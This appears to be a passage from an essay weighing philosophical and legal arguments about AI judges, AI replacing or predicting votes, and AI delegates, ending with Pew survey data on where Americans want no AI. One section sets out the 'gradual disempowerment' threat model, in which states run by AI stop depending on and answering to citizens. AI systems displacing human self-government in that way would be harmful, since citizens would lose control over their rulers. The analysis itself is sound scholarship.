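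Cass Sunstein of Harvard adds that human judges are noisy, meaning their decisions vary for no good reason. Among US judges who were randomly assigned asylum applications, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein expects an algorithm to treat identical cases identically, though it could be wrong in all of them. Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so a court would have to switch that off. Delay also matters, since India's courts have a backlog of about 30 million cases and Brazil's about 100 million. My example leaves out everyone whose case no judge ever reaches.

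### Tasioulas on how a court decides

Tasioulas answers on the ground that should suit AI best. He sets aside mercy and democracy and considers only a "thin" idea of the rule of law, on which laws must be public, clear and stable, and officials must act as the announced law says. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called this last requirement congruence. A tireless machine without prejudices looks well suited to it. Tasioulas thinks it would still fall short, for roughly this reason:

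1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and guide their lives by them.
2. A verdict fully respects that ability only if the court reached it because of the law, if someone answers for it, and if judge and litigant are both guiding themselves by the same law.
3. AI judges cannot meet these conditions, or cannot meet them as fully as people can.
4. So an AI court would fall short of the rule of law in one respect, even if every one of its verdicts matched the law.

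He illustrates this with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The doctor who treats free citizens studies the illness, talks to the patient and prescribes only with the patient's consent. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, only the free patient would have taken part in the cure.

The condition that the court decide *because of* the law can be hard for an AI system to meet. There may be no explanation of its verdict that anyone can give, or its owner may keep the explanation secret, or only engineers may understand it. The explanation may also be of the wrong kind. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, which gave mostly right answers for a bad reason. A system may also write a sound legal justification that played no part in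 producing the verdict. Volokh accepts such a justification, and asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support the result. Tasioulas calls such reasons "a fool's gold version" of what a litigant is owed.

Some of this can be tested. Someone could change a legally relevant fact in the case file and see whether the verdict changes, then change the defendant's name and see whether it stays the same. This test is easier to run on a program than on a judge, who remembers the first version of the case. The point about answering for a verdict is more durable, since Tasioulas applies it even to an old-fashioned program that does follow written legal rules. A judge can commit herself to the law, decide that it requires this result and answer for the decision. The program's designers answer for having built it, but they didn't decide the case.

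The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she worked with wanted a human judge rather than an algorithm, even though they knew the human might make more mistakes. Dhami would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something valuable, but he doesn't claim that it always outweighs accuracy.

### The Syntax Monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal philosopher at Yale, imagines a creature that has studied the patterns of characters in a vast body of legal texts. From these patterns alone, it predicts word for word and without error what a human judge would write. A country makes the creature a judge, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the creature can honestly say only that certain strings of characters tend to follow others. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that Tom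 could reasonably leave with a chuckle and keep his money.

Nobody would mind if the same creature replaced an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs only correlations. A verdict tells someone what they must do, and so needs a reason of a kind that could at least try to justify it. The argument is then:

1. A verdict is undesirable if nothing in its actual basis is even an attempt at justification.
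2. Human judges easily avoid this defect, since "there is a rule that says so" is enough.
3. AI decides purely by correlation, so its verdicts always have the defect.
4. So AI judges are undesirable in a way that human judges need not be.

The standard is deliberately low. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that even a tyrant's whim would meet it, though a whim would seldom justify anything. It is harder to show that juries meet the standard, because they give no reasons and jurors may vote for different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests that each juror at least has a reason, but isn't sure this fully answers the problem and is prepared to limit the argument to trials without juries.

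The whole argument depends on the claim that AI decides purely by correlation. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that all AI of the relevant kind predicts what people would say or approve, and that better data can make its output more accurate but can't make it more than a prediction. This describes a social media filter well, but it is less obviously true of current language models, which developers train first to predict text and then by rewarding correct answers. If a model applies a statute to the facts and reaches a different result when someone amends the statute, it is using the rule in some sense, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires very little more of a human judge.

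Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reply that the model's apparent use of a rule is still statistics. But a judge's reasoning is produced by nerve cells firing, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi still thinks it is a matter of reasons. He argues that human thought can't be reduced to what brain cells do, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to what its circuits do. Many philosophers would reject this difference, and without it his argument is weak.

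### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, does not depend on any claim that AI reasons badly. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, supposes that the AI's answer is the one human experts would have given, and argues that something is missing all the same:

1. A court that makes a life-changing decision about someone owes that person recognition respect, which everyone is due simply as a human moral agent.
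2. Showing this respect requires someone who appreciates what the decision will do to this particular life and takes responsibility for it.
3. AI can't do this, and an official who merely reads out its answer doesn't.
4. So an AI verdict fails to respect the defendant even when it is correct.

The term "recognition respect" comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Susienka thinks a judge who sentences someone to life in prison should feel the weight of doing it, and that something is wrong with a judge who feels nothing. She also objects to statistical judgment itself. A risk score like COMPAS, which some US courts use, describes people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, but she thinks the defendant deserves a judgment about their own case.

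Susienka also worries about the people who stop judging. Borrowing from the American philosopher John Dewey, she argues that citizens need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and that they lose it if they hand over the hard decisions. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to ask whether the law should be so harsh. This prediction about how judges and citizens will behave is plausible, but Susienka offers no measurements to support it.

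It is also unclear how much of the work a person must do. Susienka says that respect requires a human being to endorse the judgment for the particular defendant. A judge who read an AI recommendation, thought it through and sincerely agreed would seem to meet this requirement. But a judge who thinks each case through will sometimes overrule the AI, which may make the decisions less accurate. A judge who never overrules it keeps its 6% error rate but is probably approving its recommendations without thinking them through. Susienka expects this to be more common, because officials who supervise such systems have good reasons not to intervene.

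### Describing and evaluating

Scott Robbins, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, is more concerned with what a machine's output means than with who produced it. A descriptive output states how things are, such as that two fingerprints match. An evaluative output also says something about how things ought to be, such as that a punishment is deserved. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues that machines should give only descriptive outputs. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

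1. People should delegate an output to a machine only if they can check how well the machine performs, and only if the output doesn't need justifying reasons that the machine can't supply.
2. Evaluative outputs fail both tests.
3. Making evaluations also takes moral agency, which machines lack, and a machine that made them could change people's values.
4. So machines should describe, and people should evaluate.

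The last worry extends beyond individual cases to the meaning of evaluative words. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, Robbins (2023) says that people would lose control over which facts justify using such a word. If a machine decided thousands of assault cases, for example, its outputs might gradually settle what "reasonable force" meant. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) makes a similar distinction in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He would use the more accurate machine to find out whether a tumor is cancerous, but would leave people to decide what is right when values conflict.

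Robbins's argument, like Kozlovski's about hard choices, divides the work of a trial between AI and people. AI could help establish who fired the gun, but people would judge whether the force was reasonable and how long the sentence should be.

Robbins's distinction also casts doubt on part of my example, because we can say that a court errs in 6% of cases only if we know the right answers. DNA evidence or a later confession can show that a court convicted the wrong person, but nothing comparable shows that seven years was the wrong sentence. Volokh's test doesn't provide the right answer either, since a panel of lawyers can report only whether an opinion persuades them. Without a known right sentence for comparison, nobody can show that either human judges or machines are better at sentencing.

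### Judges who could be defendants

Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, base their case on democracy. In Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they call their principle role-reversibility:

1. In a democracy, citizens impose judgment on themselves and do not receive it from outside.
2. This is true only if the people who judge are themselves exposed to being judged and punished.
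3. An AI judge can't go to prison, lose a child or need a welfare payment.
4. So judgment by AI isn't self-rule, however accurate it is.

According to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, one of the best reasons to keep the criminal jury is that a juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God". They also say that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that trading places makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

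Actual courts meet the ideal only partly. They try foreigners and children, who can't sit on the jury. A judge could at least become a defendant, which matters more for mercy than whether the defendant could become a judge, though a wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, if its purpose is to stop one social class from being harsh to another, a machine that belongs to no class might do as well. That doesn't answer someone who values trading places for its own sake, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do.

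### The case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none strong enough. He considers whether human decisions are more accurate, whether people need to take part and hear reasons, whether machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too general, and whether machine decisions harm society at large. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends and extends Huq's case in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review.

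Huq thinks that machines often make fewer errors overall than people. Machines can be biased, but much of their bias comes from human decisions in the training data. Developers can in principle correct it mathematically, which is easier than correcting a judge. A right to human decisions could also keep institutions from changing just as the machines are improving.

Human officials also don't always give reasons. Police stop people in the street without a written justification, the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and legislatures change millions of lives without having to justify it. Human proceedings can also be hard to take part in. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm, and Huq writes that for practical purposes "both are black boxes".

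Huq's most interesting suggestion is that a machine's "impersonal and non-judgmental character" might protect dignity better than a human judge does. An overworked judge is a powerful stranger who examines a person's failings in public, perhaps for a few minutes, and may simply dislike the person. Huq adds that what feels dehumanizing now may seem ordinary to our children. Coglianese points to eBay, where customers who have used the automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute.

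Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court, and it would include due process, privacy and equality. Someone judged by a flawed algorithm would be owed a better algorithm. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Zoe McCallum came close to doing so in a November 2026 blog post, "I would rather be judged by a robot". Commenting on the post, Stephen Downes (2026) agreed that people are far more biased than AI, but answered that human judges sense countless details that they can't put into words.

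Huq does not propose an AI criminal court, however. In 2020 he thought machine decisions feasible only where officials decide many similar cases and have enough past data, as with welfare, bail and sentencing. That excluded many matters that courts settle at trial. He based this limit on what the technology could do, so it moves as the technology improves. Coglianese leaves room for an exception where a decision involves a fundamental choice between values, which is close to where Robbins and Schneier set their limit.

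Huq's description of hurried human courts is accurate. In one US case, a member of the Board of Immigration Appeals had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, and a federal court accepted this because the caseload was so heavy. It is hard to say that anyone bore the moral weight of those decisions. Tasioulas replies that human judging is valuable partly because it can live up to its ideals, which gives people something to hope for. That is a good reason to reform a court, but it does little for an appellant whose case gets ten minutes.

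### What to say to the 4,000

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the most uncompromising position. They want to keep some areas of human judgment even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense", which means accepting the 4,000 errors for the sake of self-government. But a man whom the court has wrongly imprisoned might question whether this is self-government for him.

Tasioulas can't dismiss the 4,000 wrong verdicts, because a verdict that departs from the law is a failure of congruence. In the example, the rule of law therefore gives reasons for both human judges and the AI court. He also accepts that reciprocity between judge and litigant loses value, perhaps all of it, when decisions systematically depart from the law. Susienka similarly allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks that people be honest about what they are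 giving up. Neither says how many errors would be too many. If the AI court's error rate fell to 1%, insisting on human judges would mean 9,000 more wrong outcomes, and it becomes hard to believe that the answer would stay the same.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to the choice itself, arguing that courts are slow and inconsistent largely because governments underfund them, so a country could hire more judges instead of buying machines. More judges would help with errors that come from haste, but probably wouldn't do much about the gap between the asylum judges at 5% and 88%, which doesn't look like a result of tiredness. Real AI systems also may not match the invented one. Frank Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, reports that Michigan's automated unemployment benefits system charged more than 40,000 people with fraud or overpayment, and that 93% of the charges were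 wrong.

Limiting the right to serious cases, as Susienka and Pasquale do, raises a further difficulty. They want a human judge for a prison sentence because it calls for more respect than a parking fine. But a mistake about a prison sentence also does more harm. Higher stakes strengthen the argument for accuracy as well as the argument for respect, so they can't by themselves show that serious cases are the ones to keep from AI.

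### Letting people choose

One compromise is to let each defendant choose between a human court and an AI court. If half chose each, the human court would make 5,000 errors and the AI court 3,000. The total of 8,000 is 2,000 more than if everyone used AI, but the defendants facing the greater risk would have accepted it. Susienka would allow an AI judge for defendants who want one, such as members of a group that human judges have long treated unfairly.

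But a verdict usually affects someone other than the person choosing the court. A guilty defendant will prefer whichever court is more likely to acquit him by mistake, and his victim has no say in the choice. In a civil dispute, the two sides may want different courts, and granting one side's preference imposes it on the other.

Pasquale, an American law professor, fears that a choice offered by the state would not stay free for long. He imagines that a disability office offers people an extra $20 a month. In exchange, they let a program read their social media accounts and decide whether they are fit to work, with no appeal. His argument against enforcing the deal is roughly this:

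1. In any serious dispute with the state, due process includes a chance to explain one's case, a human judge, an explanation and an appeal.
2. People in urgent need can't properly weigh the loss of these rights against quick money, especially if nobody can inspect the program.
3. Each person who accepts also puts pressure on those who refuse.
4. So courts should not let the state buy these rights.

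The pressure to accept an automated decision works like the pressure to list grades on a résumé. When only a few applicants list their grades, leaving them out means nothing. Once most do, employers suspect anyone who doesn't, and soon all but the weakest applicants feel they have to list theirs. Officials might wonder what someone who insists on a human judge is hiding, and a fraud-detection program might learn to treat the refusal as a warning sign.

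This argument is persuasive about the $20, but less so about a well-informed defendant who isn't paid to choose the AI court and wants it because it makes fewer mistakes. Defendants can already give up a jury trial for a lighter sentence. Pasquale points out how coercive that can be when a prosecutor threatens a hundred-year sentence after trial and offers five to eight years for a plea, but the fault there lies in the threat. His argument also assumes that the right to a human judge is among those worth protecting. He takes that assumption partly from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, so his argument can't persuade someone who has rejected theirs.

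In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Harry Meliniotis (2026) proposes a middle course for English construction disputes. If the parties read an AI system's answer and then agree to settle on those terms, a court should enforce the settlement, because the parties made the binding decision themselves. If they agree in advance to accept the system's answer, whatever it is, a court should refuse enforcement, because no person will have taken responsibility for the result. This would let many people benefit from an accurate machine, but it would not help a party whose opponent rejects the AI's answer. That party would be left with the human court and its 10%.

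### Appeal to a human judge

The other common compromise is to let the AI decide first and allow the loser to appeal to a human judge. Whether this reduces errors depends on who appeals. Suppose that everyone who wrongly lost appeals, and that the human judge hears each case afresh and still errs 10% of the time. The judge corrects 5,400 of the AI court's 6,000 mistakes and misses 600. If a tenth of the 94,000 people who rightly lost also appeal, the judge wrongly overturns 940 of those 9,400 verdicts. The total is 1,540 errors, far fewer than either court would make alone.

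But if every loser appeals, the human judge decides all 100,000 cases and the errors return to 10,000. If more than about 57% of those who rightly lost file an appeal, the country would get fewer errors with no appeals. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every loser would have good grounds to appeal, because he believes no AI verdict has a proper basis. A full human rehearing would provide one, but it would also make the AI's work redundant.

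The calculation assumes that the judge ignores the AI's answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects that overworked judges will be tempted to confirm it, in which case most of the 6,000 errors would remain and the human review would add little more than a signature. Meliniotis thinks the problem starts earlier, when a judge lets AI summarize the arguments and pick out the main issues, because the AI's selection then shapes what the judge considers from the start. He would restrict AI to clerical work, or at most to helping judges express conclusions they have already reached. That would keep the reasoning the judge's own, but it would give up most of the gain in accuracy.

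A real appeal therefore eases the conflict more than a free choice of court does, provided that judges have time to rehear cases and that most people who rightly lost don't appeal. Some conflict remains, because people who never appeal have no human judge, and those who do appeal accept a human judge's mistakes.

### Which reasons would outlast better AI

Current models can write legal reasons in plain language that a litigant can read and dispute. This weakens the complaints about secrecy and technical complexity, though a court would still need evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Tasioulas's demand for explanations and Robbins's complaint that AI can't justify its evaluations are therefore largely provisional grounds for exclusion. Ebrahimi Afrouzi presents the Syntax Monster as a permanent objection, but it fails if AI can decide on the basis of a rule, and current models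 may well be able to. Downes's reply to McCallum is also provisional, since it relies on AI still being a "toy" compared with the brain.

The demand that someone answer for the verdict is principled, because no gain in accuracy would satisfy it, though it assumes that AI isn't a moral agent. Susienka argues that even if AI became one, it would still lack the obligations that people have to one another. Role-reversibility is also principled, because getting better at judging would bring a machine no closer to meeting it. The machine would have to become something that a court could punish. Robbins's view that people should decide what words like "cruel" and "reasonable" mean would also hold however much AI improved. Pasquale's ban on selling the right to a human decision is only as principled as the reasons for having that right.

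These principled reasons are strongest for sentencing and other evaluative questions, where there is no agreed error rate to weigh against them, and weakest where a court only has to find out what happened. If a machine is better at identifying who fired a gun, someone wrongly convicted of firing it by a human court still has a valid complaint, even if the judge felt responsible for the verdict.

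## Philosophical arguments about elections and self-government

Nothing could prove that an electorate chose the wrong president in the way that a later confession can prove a verdict wrong. Whether it makes sense to call the electorate's choice wrong depends on the purpose of elections, about which political philosophers hold two main kinds of view.

### What elections are for

On an instrumental view, elections are worth having for their results. Governments that have to win elections may be quicker to prevent a famine, and citizens can remove a bad government without a civil war. On a procedural view, elections are worth having because citizens use them to authorize their rulers, and each citizen has the same say.

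In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that decision-making should be judged by both its results and its procedure, because either standard alone has odd implications. If only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses might be justified when it produced more accurate decisions. Someone who cared only about procedure might have to accept one that treated everybody with respect but plainly led to disaster.

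An instrumental view, which values elections only for their results, can support keeping AI out of them, but only provisionally. Voters may know things about their own lives that no system knows, and rulers tend to get worse when nobody can remove them. But suppose an AI system chose better governments than voters do, and people could reliably switch it off if it stopped doing so. Someone with this view would then have no reason to hold elections. They might say that voting also teaches people to think about public affairs, but something else might produce that result too.

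On a procedural view, even if an AI system made better choices than voters, that would not justify replacing elections, because citizens would not have made those choices. This is a principled reason to keep elections outside AI optimization, but it cannot rest on equal treatment alone. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, has pointed out that a coin toss between two candidates also treats every citizen equally. However, a coin toss gives no role to the citizens' own judgment.

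### Rule by the knowledgeable

Estlund is best known for his work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. The case for it is simple:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. People who know better should have authority over people who know less.
4. So the knowledgeable should rule.

The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains that Estlund accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He argues that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people can disagree about who is wise, and can suspect any educated elite of biases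 that nobody has noticed yet. Among the procedures that pass this test, Estlund wants the one that makes the best decisions.

Estlund's reply still works if we replace "some people" in the argument with "an AI system". Knowing the best tax rate doesn't give a system the right to set it. The exclusion is principled, but Estlund's test would no longer require it if all reasonable people came to accept rule by AI.

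*Authority and Expertise* argues against epistocracy without any such test. It holds that an expert's authority is justified only if obeying the expert makes up for people's own unreliability and doesn't leave them facing much the same problem again. A voter who can't judge economic policy may be equally unable to judge which AI system is good at it. A long public record of success would help voters judge this, so the argument is a more provisional reason to exclude AI than Estlund's.

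By contrast, the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that citizens have a right to have political power over them exercised competently, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. He thinks letting everyone vote violates this right, so in most cases only citizens with enough political competence should vote. According to the blog Bet On It, Brennan denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer that expertise entitles people to rule. He claims instead that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. He concedes that epistocracy, the restriction of political power to the competent, seems to fail Estlund's test, but he thinks it is less unjust than universal suffrage.

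The implications of Brennan's argument for AI depend on how much competence it requires. If voters only need to know some basic facts about government, many people will qualify, and the argument gives no special reason to replace them with AI. But if competence means deciding about as well as the best decision maker available, then once a good enough AI system exists, no one will qualify, including the voters Brennan wants to keep. Brennan would give the vote to competent citizens, not machines, but someone who accepts a right to competent rule needs a further reason to exclude machines.

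### Predicting a million votes

An AI system could also leave the choice of goals to the people and work out what they want. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 voters and two candidates, Rivera and Cole. If everyone voted, Rivera would win by 502,500 to 497,500, a margin of 5,000. A model predicts each person's vote with 99% accuracy, so it is wrong about 10,000 people. The country could save money by counting the predictions instead of holding the election.

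Each error takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two. If the error rate is the same for both candidates' voters, the model misreads about 5,025 of Rivera's voters and 4,975 of Cole's, and Rivera's expected margin drops from 5,000 to 4,900. Chance will typically move the margin by about 200 votes in either direction. For Cole to win, chance would have to move it about 25 times that much, so the model is almost certain to name the right winner.

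If all 10,000 errors favor Cole, the margin moves by 20,000 and Cole wins by 15,000. But Cole wins whenever more than 6,250 of the errors affect Rivera's voters.

Lopsided errors are quite likely, because people often change their minds for the same reason. If Cole lost some supporters over a scandal last week, a model trained on older data will still count them as his. The 99% figure doesn't show how the errors are divided. The figure would also be hard to confirm, since ballots are secret, and once the country gave up elections there would be no new votes to compare with the predictions.

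Even if the errors fall evenly and Rivera rightly wins, she would hold power only because a model predicted that people would give it to her. Voting is an act, like signing a contract, and an accurate prediction that someone will sign doesn't bind them. Citizens could authorize the model by referendum, which would give its results some authority. But they would need another real vote to withdraw that authority, so they couldn't give up voting altogether.

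If a model's predictions replaced votes, voters would lose the chance to change their minds. Some people decide in the booth, and some think seriously about the candidates only because they have to choose. A prediction describes voters as they were when the data ended. Candidates would also have a reason to try to influence the data the model uses, which is an example of Goodhart's law, and a voter who knew that her shopping counted toward the result might change what she buys to influence it. The state would also hold a very good guess at how each citizen would vote, which the secret ballot exists to prevent.

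Finally, Cole's supporters could not check the result. With paper ballots, they can watch officials count and demand a recount, but running the model again would only repeat its answer. Experts could inspect the code, but finding out whether the predictions match what people would choose means holding an election. This should also matter to people who care only about results, because losers who can't check an outcome have less reason to accept it peacefully.

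### Danaher on algocracy

Danaher's main concern is government by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. In such a system, algorithms collect and organize the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in making them, even though human officials may still sign every decision.

Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He uses the example of an Amazon warehouse, where staff used to put books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software now puts each item wherever there is space, which is more efficient, but workers can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will go the same way. Taxpayers are subject to coercion, so he thinks they should be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to pick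 out likely tax evaders, not just be told that the system does this. They wouldn't need to examine every line of its code.

This argument applies more to tax offices, ministries and courts than to polling stations. It would be a reason not to replace votes with predictions nobody can understand. It hardly applies to campaigning, because a campaign advertisement doesn't coerce anyone.

Danaher also does not conclude that governments should keep algorithms out. They help to catch tax evaders, and programmers might make them less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep citizens involved and finds problems with all of them. Review by people would mostly mean review by experts, which brings back epistocracy. A personal AI assistant for each citizen might help, but he notes that the strongest chess players did not make the best human-computer teams, because they overruled the computer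 too often. Citizens with good assistants might similarly do best by obeying them.

Few people understand the tax code now, either. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise we should escape if we can. But the comparison suggests that what matters is how much people can understand, and they can understand more with AI than he expected in 2016. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a more moderate conclusion from similar premises. He starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's requirement that the grounds of major institutions "should stand up to public scrutiny". He argues that whoever uses AI in such institutions should therefore give a reason the public could accept, test the system beforehand and explain its performance in nontechnical language. Better systems could meet these conditions for using AI.

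### When governments no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that a country could lose self-government even if it kept every ballot on paper. They distinguish between people's explicit influence on a state, mainly through voting, and the implicit influence they have because the state depends on them to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff its offices. A police officer, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve their citizens.

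Some writers compare a state run by AI to states that live on oil money, which often listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on AI profits paid for an automated police force, a government would lose less by ignoring the public. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean.

If this is right, keeping AI out of the vote protects very little, and a country would have to limit AI across government and the economy. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more people must give up under a limit, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that keep to their limits may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because AI may by then be shaping the culture in which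 voters form their opinions.

Unlike most arguments for provisional exclusions, this one gets stronger as AI improves. It holds even if every system works properly and obeys. But it is still an argument about results, and it would no longer hold if something else kept governments responsive to people they didn't need.

The prediction is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Norway remains firmly democratic despite its great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the state, so it doesn't show what would happen to a government that needed nobody.

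### Hartzog and Silbey on civic institutions

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, want to protect much more than the vote. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), they argue that AI as now designed weakens institutions even when people use it as intended, because staff lose their skills, decisions no longer pass through people who might object, and people have less to do with one another.

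Hartzog and Silbey build their case about democracy on *Bowling Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of how Americans withdrew from community life in the last third of the twentieth century. Putnam argued that people who serve on committees together learn to trust each other and to combine their demands. Hartzog and Silbey accept that AI can help people write complaints, but someone still has to bring together those who complain about the buses and those who complain about the schools, and persuade each group to support the other. They expect AI to spread through small conveniences. School boards already use it to draft policies, and states might next use it to write the arguments for and against a ballot measure.

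The evidence for this argument is too thin to justify keeping AI out of most of civic life, including campaigns. The decline Putnam described began decades before chatbots, so it shows that civic life can decay but not that AI will make it worse. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarizes a reply by Andrew Perlman, who asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. They seem to be comparing it with institutions that work as they should. AI that helps a night-shift worker send in comments may be an improvement on a public hearing that almost nobody attends.

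They are more convincing about replacing elections. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI president could talk to every person, understand their preferences in depth and "optimize for the collective preferences of humanity" or of US citizens. Hartzog and Silbey quote the historian Jill Lepore, who asks whether it would be tyranny to be ruled by corporate-owned machines under rules the people have no say in.

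The French mathematician Condorcet described a further problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of citizens want to fund hospitals first, then schools, then roads. Another third prefer schools, then roads, then hospitals, and the rest prefer roads, then hospitals, then schools. Two-thirds then prefer hospitals to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to roads, and two-thirds prefer roads to hospitals. Whatever the AI president funds, two-thirds of citizens would prefer something else. Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences doesn't help, because there is no collective preference to optimize until somebody chooses a rule for combining them. Elections also need such a rule, but voters can know what it is and campaign to change it.

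### Software delegates that vote for citizens

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposes using AI to give citizens more say. In a 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he imagined a senate made up of software agents, one representing each citizen. On his website *Augmented Democracy*, he explains that each agent would predict how its owner would vote on bills rather than candidates. Owners would choose the prediction program from an open market, decide what data to give it, correct its mistakes and withdraw at any time. Hidalgo suggests unofficial, non-binding experiments and says he doesn't want to replace existing democracies.

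He argues that people lack time. Madrid let residents decide how to spend up to 30 million euros in one round, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website where citizens can vote on senate bills gets only a few thousand votes per bill. Candidates also offer bundles of policies, and a voter may like one candidate's position on taxes and another's on schools.

Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, tested the idea on policies from the programs of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted people's preferences better than a rule that assumed people always back their own side's proposals. That rule is easy to beat, but the result does suggest that the candidates' bundles of policies fit people badly. Hidalgo himself thought the technology wasn't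 ready, and complained that his voice assistant wasn't very useful. Today's models are far better at reading a bill, so that reason for waiting has mostly gone.

Delegates avoid many of the prediction model's problems. Citizens can appoint and dismiss their own delegates, which gives them more control than they have over a member of parliament. They can also change their minds and check how their delegate voted. Danaher's doubts about AI assistants still apply, because someone with hundreds of bills to review will probably stop looking. The delegates' errors may also favor one side. If 400,000 of a million citizens used the same program, and it misread 2% of them in the same direction, the margin on a bill would move by 16,000 votes. A market with many programs would reduce this risk, but people tend to pick the most popular one.

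A procedural view of elections is therefore compatible with AI delegates, but it gives a good reason to keep their votes advisory unless citizens confirm them. It also gives a good reason to keep electing representatives, who have to defend their votes in public and negotiate with people who disagree. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among possible remedies, since people may need them to keep up with institutions that already use AI.

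### Parties, pollsters and advertisers

Elections have always involved optimization. Pollsters test slogans, parties decide which doors to knock on, and Hidalgo notes in his talk that using personal data to target political propaganda "is not new". If this is compatible with self-government, it is hard to see why a party should not use AI to decide where to send its volunteers.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI out of campaigning altogether, but it doesn't justify everything campaigns already do. American parties have used software to draw voting districts that protect their own seats, and many voters consider this cheating because it works. On a procedural view, citizens authorize a government only if they use their own judgment, so lying to them or secretly exploiting their fears is wrong whether a consultant or a chatbot does it.

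AI could still make these old wrongs more common. A chatbot can have a different private conversation with each of a million voters. Opponents won't know what it told them, so they can't answer it as they could a television advertisement. Requiring campaigns to disclose these conversations and keep records that rivals can inspect would address much of this without a ban. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how persuasive the conversations are, which experiments can measure.

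## Surveys of where people want no AI

Walzer would have us look at what people actually care about, and Estlund asks what every reasonable point of view could accept, but neither conducted a poll. Pollsters have since begun to ask people where AI doesn't belong, mostly in the United States.

### Pew's list of roles for AI

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report the findings. The respondents belong to a panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. They said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in various areas, or that they weren't sure. About 2,500 people answered for each area, and Pew Research Center (2025) gives these percentages:

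| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
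| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |

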